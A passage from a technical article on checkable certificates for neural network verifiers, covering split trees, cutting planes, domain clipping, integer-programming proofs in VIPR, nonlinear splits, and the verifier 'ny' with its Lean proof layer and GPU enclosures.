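| | Leaf with p₂ ≤ 0 | Leaf with p₂ ≥ 1 | Multiplier |
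|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe condition | y₁ − ½y₂ ≤ −¼ | y₁ − ½y₂ ≤ −¼ | 1 |
| First neuron | −y₁ ≤ 0 | x − y₁ ≤ 0 | 1 |
| Second neuron | y₂ − 2p₂ ≤ 0 | y₂ − 2x + 2p₂ ≤ 2 | ½ |
| Split | p₂ ≤ 0 | −p₂ ≤ −1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 ≤ −¼ | 0 ≤ −¼ | |

Both leaves end in a contradiction. They also cover every case, because p₂ is a whole number and so must be either at most 0 or at least 1. A checker would confirm this at each split and then add up the inequalities at each leaf. (The earlier proof had four leaves because it split the first neuron before the second, which didn't help.)

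The split works because it removes fractional phases. Gokavarapu proves that if p can take any value from 0 to 1, the MILP constraints allow exactly the same neuron inputs and outputs as the linear relaxation. The troublesome point has p₂ = ½, so it is in neither leaf.

ny can pass problems to AY's MILP solver if the user builds it with an optional feature. alabsystems writes that ny then returns "supported certificates", without specifying whether these include split trees. The documented certificate therefore provides exact evidence for one leaf, the root box, but no evidence of coverage for a search with many leaves.

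### Clean and the Lean proofs

ny checks each certificate before writing it. A separate program from the same project, called Clean, can then replay the certificate. alabsystems describes Clean as an external kernel checker that replays certificates "end-to-end", which may include deriving the premises from the network. ny's proof layer loads Clean through Lake, Lean's package manager.

According to ny's page, the project publishes Clean alongside the verifier, but AY's page labels Clean a "development-only integration". That label may be out of date, because AY's page also gives it to ny, whose source code is public. Users who cannot obtain Clean could write their own checker, because the certificate consists only of inequalities and fractions.

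Lean proofs cover the mathematical lemmas behind the certificates. For other parts of ny, alabsystems uses different methods:

- Kani, a tool that checks Rust code for all inputs within set limits, verifies a copy of the code that computes the lines for single neurons. The work of connecting this copy to the code that ny actually runs is still in progress.
- A formal model in the specification language TLA+ covers the rules for when ny may issue an answer.
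- About 11,800 tests and four programs that generate random inputs look for errors. One of the four checks that the computed bounds contain the values from actual runs of the network.

The project also uses Lean in two of its benchmark results. On SAT ReLU, whose networks encode logical formulas, a Lean program replayed proofs that the formulas behind all 50 unsatisfiable instances have no solution. These proofs do cover an entire search with many cases, but they are about the formulas, so a reader must also trust the translation between formula and network.

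The other result concerns Cersyve, a benchmark of nine control systems. alabsystems reports that five are safe for an unlimited number of time steps. The argument is by induction. If a system starts in a safe state and every step from a safe state leads to another safe state, it never becomes unsafe. Lean's kernel checks the induction theorem, but the safety conclusion also depends on ny's "verified" answers about single steps. If one of those answers were false, the theorem would still be correct, but it would no longer establish that the system is safe.

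### Enclosures on the GPU

Only some of ny's answers come with certificates, so most depend on floating-point arithmetic. alabsystems states that all arithmetic leading to an answer has certified bounds on its rounding error. On a GPU, ny computes 32-bit enclosures, which are intervals intended to contain the exact value despite rounding. This code uses the wgpu library to run on GPUs from several manufacturers.

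Error bounds of this kind assume that the GPU rounds each operation as the IEEE 754 floating-point standard requires. If a GPU driver used a less accurate method, an enclosure could miss the exact value. At startup, ny therefore tests whether every GPU conforms to the standard. This can detect a GPU that always rounds incorrectly, but a short test can cover only a tiny fraction of possible operations. The page does not list the operations that ny tests.

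An optional version for NVIDIA GPUs runs the matrix products of CROWN in 64-bit arithmetic with cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard matrix library. cuBLAS doesn't return intervals, so ny would need to add an error bound to the results. The page doesn't explain how ny does this. It also doesn't report how many proofs ny loses because 32-bit arithmetic makes the enclosures too wide. GPUPoly lost proofs this way in Murray's tests.

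ny recomputes the certified bound in exact fractions, so a GPU error cannot make a correctly checked certificate false. When a "verified" answer has no certificate, users have to trust the enclosures and the code that computes them.

### Competition mode

When the Lean proof layer is enabled, ny emits certificates by default. The option `--competition-mode` turns this off, and the command for running competition instances sets it automatically. The stated reason is "to maximize verify-rate", meaning to prove more properties within the time limit. alabsystems says the option never weakens the soundness of an answer.

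A true answer is still true without a certificate, but whoever receives it has to trust ny. The competition's current rules give teams no reason to spend time on certificates.

AY can be stricter than ny about missing evidence. With the option `--proof`, a run fails unless AY can write a proof file, and with `--strict-proofs`, AY answers "unknown" instead of trusting an unproven step. ny's page describes no comparable option, so a user who wants only certified answers has to check whether ny wrote a certificate.

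### Evidence from outside the project

No independent evaluation of ny appears to exist. It was not among the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition. The repository contains results on the 2025 competition's benchmarks, but the project's developers ran these tests themselves and did not keep the counterexamples. alabsystems calls ny "pre-1.0 research software" and cautions that the results are not an official ranking.

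AY and Clean come from the same project as ny, and project policy forbids using other developers' solvers in any computation that leads to an answer. This avoids a dependence on Gurobi, but one misunderstanding could affect both the verifier and its checker. AY has had at least one serious error. In June 2026 the project withdrew it from a planned competition category after confirming that it had reported a solution to a problem that had none. In ny, such an error would produce a false counterexample, which rerunning the network should expose. A false report that no solution exists would be more dangerous, because it could support a false "verified".

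The project has published no figures on certificate size or checking time. A network with 784 inputs, six hidden layers of 500 neurons and ten outputs has about 1.6 million weights. If the premises include each weight as a fraction of about 20 characters, the file for one property would be roughly 33 MB. Most of that would be a copy of the network, so a format that refers to the original network file could make the certificate much smaller. A certificate for many leaves would need to store the weights only once.

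## Runs with cutting planes, clipped domains and integer programming

ny's documented certificate covers a single bound on an undivided box. A certificate with splits, α and β covers much more, but α,β-CROWN also closes leaves with steps that such a certificate cannot describe. According to the team's own description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, the 2026 version uses cutting planes from two methods (GCP-CROWN and BICCOS), splits on general nonlinear functions (GenBaB), and integer programming for smaller networks. Kaulen and colleagues list another method as new in 2025: Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a domain from the search. Each of these steps is sound only under conditions that a replay of α and β does not test.

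### Cuts in bound propagation

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that tightens the relaxation without excluding anything the network can do. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which adds cuts to the backward pass. A cut can combine the inputs, outputs and phase variables p (1 for active, 0 for inactive) of neurons from any layers.

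The network certified by hand shows how much one cut can do. Its margin is 0.25 + y₁ − 0.5y₂, where y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(2x). One pass over the root box gave only −0.25, because the relaxation allowed y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1 at the same time. The inequality y₂ ≤ 2y₁ holds for every input and excludes that point. The verifier may therefore add β(y₂ − 2y₁) to the margin for any β ≥ 0, since this term is never positive for a real input. With β = ½ the result is

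0.25 + y₁ − 0.5y₂ + 0.5y₂ − y₁ = 0.25.

The cut proves the property on the whole box without any splits, where the earlier certificate needed four leaves.

Zhang and colleagues prove that every α between 0 and 1 and every β ≥ 0 gives a valid lower bound for the relaxation with the cuts included. β-CROWN is the special case in which the only cuts are the split conditions. The theorem assumes that the cuts hold, but the procedure accepts any linear inequality, true or false. For example, applying the false cut y₂ ≤ y₁ with β = 0.75 to the altered margin m* = 0.25 + y₁ − 0.75y₂ gives 0.25 + 0.25y₁, which is at least 0.25. The multiplier is in range and the intermediate bounds are correct, yet at x = 1, where y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 2, the cut fails and the margin is −0.25. A checker therefore needs a proof of each cut before using it in a leaf.

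In the published version, the cuts come from CPLEX, a commercial integer-programming solver, because Gurobi cannot export its cuts. CPLEX runs on the CPU with its branching switched off, while the GPU continues the search and adds new cuts as they arrive. CPLEX derives all the cuts for the root problem, so they hold in every subproblem. A certificate can therefore prove each cut once and then list the cuts used at each leaf, with their multipliers. The lists will differ between leaves because those closed early had fewer cuts available.

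GCP-CROWN uses only the finished inequality, which doesn't show how CPLEX derived it. Many standard cuts come from rounding. For example, 2p₁ + 2p₂ ≤ 3 implies p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1.5, and since both variables are whole numbers, p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1. A certificate would record the multiplier ½ and the rounding step. Without such a derivation, someone has to prove the cut again by showing that no permitted state violates it. This is easy for y₂ ≤ 2y₁, because y₂ is zero when the second neuron is inactive and 2x when it is active, and y₁ is never below zero or x. For a cut across hundreds of neurons, it is an integer program of its own. The proof also depends on the intermediate bounds at the root, which are part of the problem given to CPLEX.

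Phase variables require one more step in the replay. In the integer program, the upper constraints on y are y ≤ u·p and y ≤ z − l(1 − p). Adding them with weights −l/(u − l) and u/(u − l) cancels the phase variable p and gives the usual upper line. If a cut contains p, Zhang and colleagues choose other weights with a formula that absorbs as much of the cut's p term as possible. A checker can accept any two non-negative weights that add up to 1, and then set p to 0 or 1, whichever makes the remaining p term smaller.

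### Cuts from closed subproblems

BICCOS obtains its cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has closed leaf A, in which neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is inactive. The excluded pattern (1, 1, 0) becomes the inequality

p₁ + p₂ − p₃ ≤ 1.

The left side equals 2 for the excluded pattern and at most 1 for the other seven.

Unlike a cut from CPLEX, this one may exclude actual inputs. It is safe because the bound on leaf A already proves that the margin is positive for those inputs, so none of them can be a counterexample. The cut therefore depends on the proof of leaf A, which the checker must accept first. The cut is also valid for only one margin. If a classifier has nine margins and leaf A proves the first, an input in leaf A may still violate the second, so the checker must not use the cut there.

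In this form the cut doesn't help with any other leaf of the same tree, because every other leaf has at least one of the three neurons in the opposite phase and so satisfies the inequality automatically. To help with other leaves, a cut has to exclude a shorter pattern. If the bound stays positive when neuron 1 is undecided, the excluded pattern is (any, 1, 0) and the cut is p₂ ≤ p₃. This cut also excludes leaf B, which has the pattern (0, 1, 0), so the verifier can skip that leaf. The checker has to replay the bound for the shorter pattern even if β was zero for neuron 1, because leaf A also used that neuron's exact output in place of the relaxation.

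Another way to derive p₂ ≤ p₃ is to prove leaves A and B separately and combine the proofs, but this risks circular reasoning. A faulty exporter could record that the cut follows from A and B, and that B closes because it contradicts the cut. In leaf B the cut becomes 1 ≤ 0, so a large enough multiplier raises the bound arbitrarily high. Each inference is valid on its own, but the cut and B depend on each other, and B may still contain a counterexample.

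A checker can rule out circular dependencies by numbering all leaves and cuts and allowing each one to depend only on earlier ones. The order of events in the run works as the numbering, because the verifier cannot apply a cut before deriving it. An exporter that sorts the leaves by their position in the tree would lose this order and have to store the dependencies separately.

APTPchecker doesn't need the cuts, but a leaf that the verifier closed easily with a cut may be much harder for Gurobi without it.

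### Parts of a box that disappear

After bounding a box, α,β-CROWN has a plane a·x + c that lies at or below the margin. If the plane is negative somewhere in the box, the whole box is not yet proved, but every input where the plane is positive is proved. Clip-and-Verify uses this to shrink the box to the smallest one that contains all the unproved inputs.

For the hand-certified network, again on the root box [−1, 1], the backward pass with α = 1 gives m(x) ≥ −0.25 + 0.5x. This bound is −0.75 at x = −1, so the box stays open, but it is positive for every x above 0.5. The verifier therefore keeps only [−1, 0.5] and splits it at its midpoint, −0.25. The lower bound is 0.25 on the left leaf and 0.08 on the right, so no open boxes remain and the verifier returns "verified".

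The answer is correct, but a coverage test would reject the list because the two leaves have a total length of 1.5, while the root box has a length of 2. TorchLean's documented exporter would hide the problem by writing [−1, 0.5] as the root box.

The certificate must therefore include the removed part with its own proof, most simply as an ordinary leaf. The plane is zero at x = 0.5, so the verifier should clip slightly further out, for example at 0.51. The leaf [0.51, 1] uses the root's α and intermediate bounds, and the plane's minimum there is 0.005. The middle leaf now extends to 0.51, and its bound is still 0.08 with α = 0.68 and the upper line 0.68z₂ + 0.34. The three leaves fill the root box, so the coverage test needs no special rule.

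With several inputs, the new upper end for an input xᵢ with a positive coefficient is

(−c − the minimum of the other terms)/aᵢ,

and a similar formula raises the lower end if the coefficient is negative. Suppose the plane is x₁ + x₂ − 1 and both inputs lie between 0 and 2. Both upper ends drop to 1, and three quarters of the area disappears. What has gone is an L-shaped region, which a certificate can describe as two overlapping boxes, one with x₁ ≥ 1 and one with x₂ ≥ 1. One plane with n inputs produces at most n such boxes, and a single replay of the parent's backward pass proves them all.

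The program splits a box, then clips both halves with the parent's plane. If the plane proves an entire half, the program removes that half before computing a bound for it, so an exporter that records only subproblems with computed bounds would miss it. As with the cuts from BICCOS, each removal applies only to the margin whose plane justified it.

Clipping works differently after a neuron split. If a branch requires z ≥ 0 and Az·x + cz is an upper plane for z, every input in the branch must also satisfy Az·x + cz ≥ 0. The verifier can remove inputs that fail this condition because they belong to the other branch. Removing them doesn't affect coverage by activation patterns, and the certificate only has to prove that the upper plane is valid.

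### Intermediate bounds after clipping

Clipping is useful mainly because a smaller box allows tighter intermediate bounds. In the example, clipping at 0.5 lowers the upper bound on z₂ from 2 to 1. The new bound is false in the removed part, where z₂ reaches 2, so the leaf for that part must use the parent's bounds. A checker could keep one table of bounds for the whole run when the verifier fixed l and u at the root, but doing so with clipping would make it accept false proofs.

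Clip-and-Verify has two methods for tightening these bounds. One of them, relaxed clipping, stores each neuron's lower and upper planes from an earlier pass, then recomputes the lower plane's minimum and the upper plane's maximum over the smaller box. The α,β-CROWN Team reports that this can take 0.3 seconds per subproblem on a network with layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, compared with 10 seconds for propagating all the bounds again.

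A checker could use the same shortcut. For the network in the earlier estimate, with 784 inputs and six layers of 500 neurons, two planes per neuron contain about 4.7 million coefficients. After proving the planes once, the checker would need about 10 milliseconds per leaf to derive all the intermediate bounds. On one core, 200,000 leaves would take half an hour, compared with three weeks for full recomputation. The stored planes give looser bounds than full recomputation, so this works only for leaves that the verifier closed with them.

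Complete clipping is tighter and requires more evidence. It bounds a neuron over only the inputs that satisfy the known linear constraints, using a non-negative multiplier for each constraint. Suppose z = x + y, both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and a split implies x + 2y ≥ 0. Without the constraint, the lower bound on z is −2. With it, the verifier minimizes x + y − β(x + 2y), where β is the multiplier. The best β is always either zero or a value that makes one coefficient zero, so the verifier only has to compare 0, ½ and 1 here. Setting β to ½ leaves 0.5x, whose minimum is −0.5. This bound is exact because z equals −0.5 at x = −1 and y = 0.5, which satisfies the constraint.

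When there are several constraints, the verifier adjusts one multiplier at a time. In the team's tests, a round took 0.0028 seconds, while Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy. The checker doesn't repeat this search, but the certificate must contain the multipliers for every neuron whose bounds the verifier tightened this way. When many neurons are unstable, the verifier applies complete clipping only to a selection of important ones, which also keeps the certificate smaller.

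A bound can also be derived by combining two branches. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries out possible splits before choosing one. If a neuron's lower bound is −0.1 in one trial branch and 0.2 in the other, then −0.1 holds across both, and the two branch proofs are the evidence for it. The paper uses such combined bounds in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, because tighter intermediate bounds can lead α,β-CROWN's rule for choosing ReLU lines to produce a looser final bound. A checker that computes tighter intervals than the verifier did could have the same problem if it chose new lines, so it should keep the recorded slopes and upper lines, which remain valid on any smaller interval.

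### Integer programming and VIPR

For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can give the whole problem to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program, with intermediate bounds from bound propagation. Gurobi then does its own splitting and cutting. If it reports that the unsafe conditions are infeasible, α,β-CROWN returns "verified".

When Gurobi reports that an integer program is infeasible, it does not provide a certificate of that result. It can return the multipliers of a Farkas certificate for a linear program, but for an integer program it exports neither its search tree nor its cuts. A checker that runs Gurobi again only repeats the computation and does not verify it independently.

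VIPR ("Verifying Integer Programming Results") is a certificate format for such problems. A VIPR file lists the original constraints, then derives new ones and gives a reason for each. A new constraint may be an assumption that opens a branch, a weighted sum of earlier constraints, or the result of rounding. When both branches of a split lead to the same constraint, the file can list that constraint without either assumption. The proof ends with a contradiction that depends on no assumptions.

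The proof of the cut y₂ ≤ 2y₁ illustrates the method. The original constraints include y₂ ≤ 2p₂, y₂ ≤ 2x + 2(1 − p₂), y₁ ≥ 0 and y₁ ≥ x.

| Line | Derived constraint | Reason | Open assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p₂ ≤ 0 | assumption | 1 |
| 2 | y₂ ≤ 2y₁ | y₂ ≤ 2p₂, twice line 1 and twice y₁ ≥ 0 | 1 |
| 3 | p₂ ≥ 1 | assumption | 3 |
| 4 | y₂ ≤ 2y₁ | y₂ ≤ 2x + 2(1 − p₂), twice line 3 and twice y₁ ≥ x | 3 |
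| 5 | y₂ ≤ 2y₁ | resolves lines 2 and 4 | none |
| 6 | 0 ≤ −¼ | half of line 5 and the unsafe condition m ≤ 0 | none |

Line 5 relies on p₂ being a whole number, as the earlier split on p₂ did. Each line refers only to earlier ones, so the reasoning cannot be circular. The same format could therefore justify the cuts in GCP-CROWN as well as complete integer-programming proofs.

The exact version of SCIP, an open-source solver, can write VIPR files, but it is slower than Gurobi. One could run it only after Gurobi has returned "infeasible", and this step is meant for small networks anyway. A checker still has to prove the bounds l and u in the constraints and confirm that the constraints describe the right network.

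### Splits away from zero

GenBaB extends branch-and-bound to networks with functions such as tanh, sine and the softmax in transformers. It can split a neuron's input z at any point s, with z ≤ s in one half and z ≥ s in the other. For ReLU, s is zero. The certificate must record s, and both halves must use the same value of s, as with an input split. The penalty for z ≥ s becomes −β(z − s), and the argument for its validity doesn't change.

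The larger task is to prove that the lines replacing the nonlinear function bound it. Testing the two ends of the interval is enough to prove an upper line for a ReLU, but not for sine. On the interval from 0 to 3, for example, sine is 0 at one end and about 0.14 at the other, so a horizontal line at 0.2 passes the test even though sine rises to 1 in between.

A checker could use the curvature instead. The second derivatives of sine and tanh never exceed 1 in absolute value. On an interval of width w, such a function differs from the straight line between its endpoints by at most w²/8. With 30 pieces of width 0.1, the difference is at most 0.00125. A proposed upper line is therefore valid if it lies at least 0.00125 above the function at all 31 endpoints.

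The values at those points also need proof, because exact fractions cannot represent most values of sine or tanh. For example, a checker could use a series with a known error limit to prove that tanh(1) lies between 0.7615 and 0.7616. Tanh bends downward for positive inputs, so any line that is no higher than tanh at both ends of [0, 1] is a valid lower line on that interval. The line 0.76z is therefore valid, but 0.77z is too high at z = 1.

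Splitting a ReLU makes it linear, but tanh stays curved no matter how often the verifier splits it. A leaf with tanh therefore never reduces to a linear program, and tanh has no equivalent of APTPchecker's exact ReLU encoding. Softmax is harder because it combines exponentials with a division, and each operation needs proved bounds.

### A proposal for storing lemmas

Incremental certificate learning, which Gokavarapu proposed in December 2025, would collect many of these kinds of evidence in one system. The verifier keeps a shared store of lemmas, each with a certificate in exact fractions. A lemma may be a tightened bound, a linear inequality similar to a cut, or a combination of phases that cannot occur together. If the verifier has bounds for both halves of a region, it can use the weaker one as a lemma for the whole region.

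According to the paper, the time needed to check a dual bound certificate or a Farkas certificate for constraints Av ≤ b with multipliers λ grows linearly with the number of nonzero entries in A and with the length of the fractions in A, b and λ. This is because the checker computes λᵀA and λᵀb once and never has to solve the linear program.

This result is useful, but it gives only the work needed to check one certificate. It doesn't bound the number of certificates or the length of their fractions, and the short proof doesn't cover how fractions grow when the checker adds them. A network with 1.6 million weights contributes at least that many nonzero entries, so checking one certificate per leaf would take about as long as the exact replay estimated earlier.

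Some of the rules would also need correction before implementation. The paper proves that a merged bound holds on the region that was split, but it also says that the bound may be reused globally. In its own example, the output y is at most 0 for x between 0 and ½ but reaches 1 at x = 1. If the verifier split the left half again and merged the results, it would get the lemma y ≤ 0. Applied to the whole domain, that lemma would exclude outputs the network can produce and could close a leaf that contains a counterexample. A checker must therefore store the region where each lemma holds. The main algorithm, as printed, also never returns "verified", and it returns "unknown" when its list of open regions is empty.

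Gokavarapu tested none of this on real networks. The paper contains one worked example, with two ReLUs and a certificate of four multipliers, and a plan for experiments on the competition's benchmarks. It has no code and no measurements of running time, certificate size or how often a stored lemma helps. Its method of tightening bounds solves two linear programs for each quantity it tracks. For 3,000 neuron inputs, one round at one subproblem would require 6,000 linear programs, the kind of workload that GPU verifiers were designed to avoid.

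### What switching the techniques off would cost

A developer could avoid needing all this extra evidence by running α,β-CROWN with only splits, α and β. The published experiments show roughly how much worse the verifier would then perform. The first three rows below come from Zhang and colleagues and the others from the α,β-CROWN Team. Times and numbers of subproblems in the first row are averages per property, and those for input splits are totals.

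| Technique | Benchmark | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts from CPLEX | oval20, base network | 208,018 subproblems, 118 s, 3% timeouts | 2,581 subproblems, 4 s, no timeouts |
| Cuts from CPLEX | oval21 | 11 verified | 23 verified |
| Integer programming | oval21 | 11 verified | 15 verified |
| BICCOS | oval22 | 20 verified | 25 verified |
| Clipping, neuron splits | TinyImageNet | 135 verified | 140 verified |
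| BICCOS and clipping | CIFAR100 | 119 verified | 131 verified |
| Complete clipping, input splits | Lyapunov functions (lsnc) | 142 million subproblems, 115 s | 5.3 million subproblems, 84 s |
| Complete clipping, input splits | ACAS Xu | 7.2 million subproblems, 281 s, 138 verified | 1.5 million subproblems, 169 s, 139 verified |
| Complete clipping, input splits | nn4sys | 4.4 million subproblems, 1,581 s | 2.1 million subproblems, 2,846 s |

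Without BICCOS and clipping, α,β-CROWN would lose 7 of its 27 proofs on oval22, whose instances are especially hard. It would lose a smaller share on the larger image classifiers, 12 of 131 on CIFAR100 and 9 of 144 on TinyImageNet.

Integer programming has mixed results. Replacing β-CROWN with it lowered the share of verified images from 70.5% to 56.5% on an MNIST network, but raised the share from 46% to 48.5% on one small CIFAR-10 network. The available comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of GenBaB, which branches on a network's nonlinear functions, because both runs used it. In that comparison, on a vision transformer, clipping raised the share of verified properties from 59% to 61% and halved the average time.

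On the oval20 network, cuts reduce the number of subproblems by a factor of 80, so a certificate that includes them has far fewer leaves, although it must also include proofs that the cuts are valid. If the cuts are few and have short derivations, such a certificate could take less computation to check than one made only of splits, but nobody appears to have measured this.

For some control problems, switching clipping off would leave no verified answer to certify. The α,β-CROWN Team tested the stability of a neural controller for a two-dimensional quadrotor drone model. Without clipping, the run timed out after three days. With relaxed clipping it finished in 58 hours, and with complete clipping it finished in 22 hours after processing 1.1 billion subproblems. Even if only half of these were leaves and each leaf took the 5 milliseconds estimated earlier for a small network, replaying them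 would take one core about a month, or 64 cores half a day.
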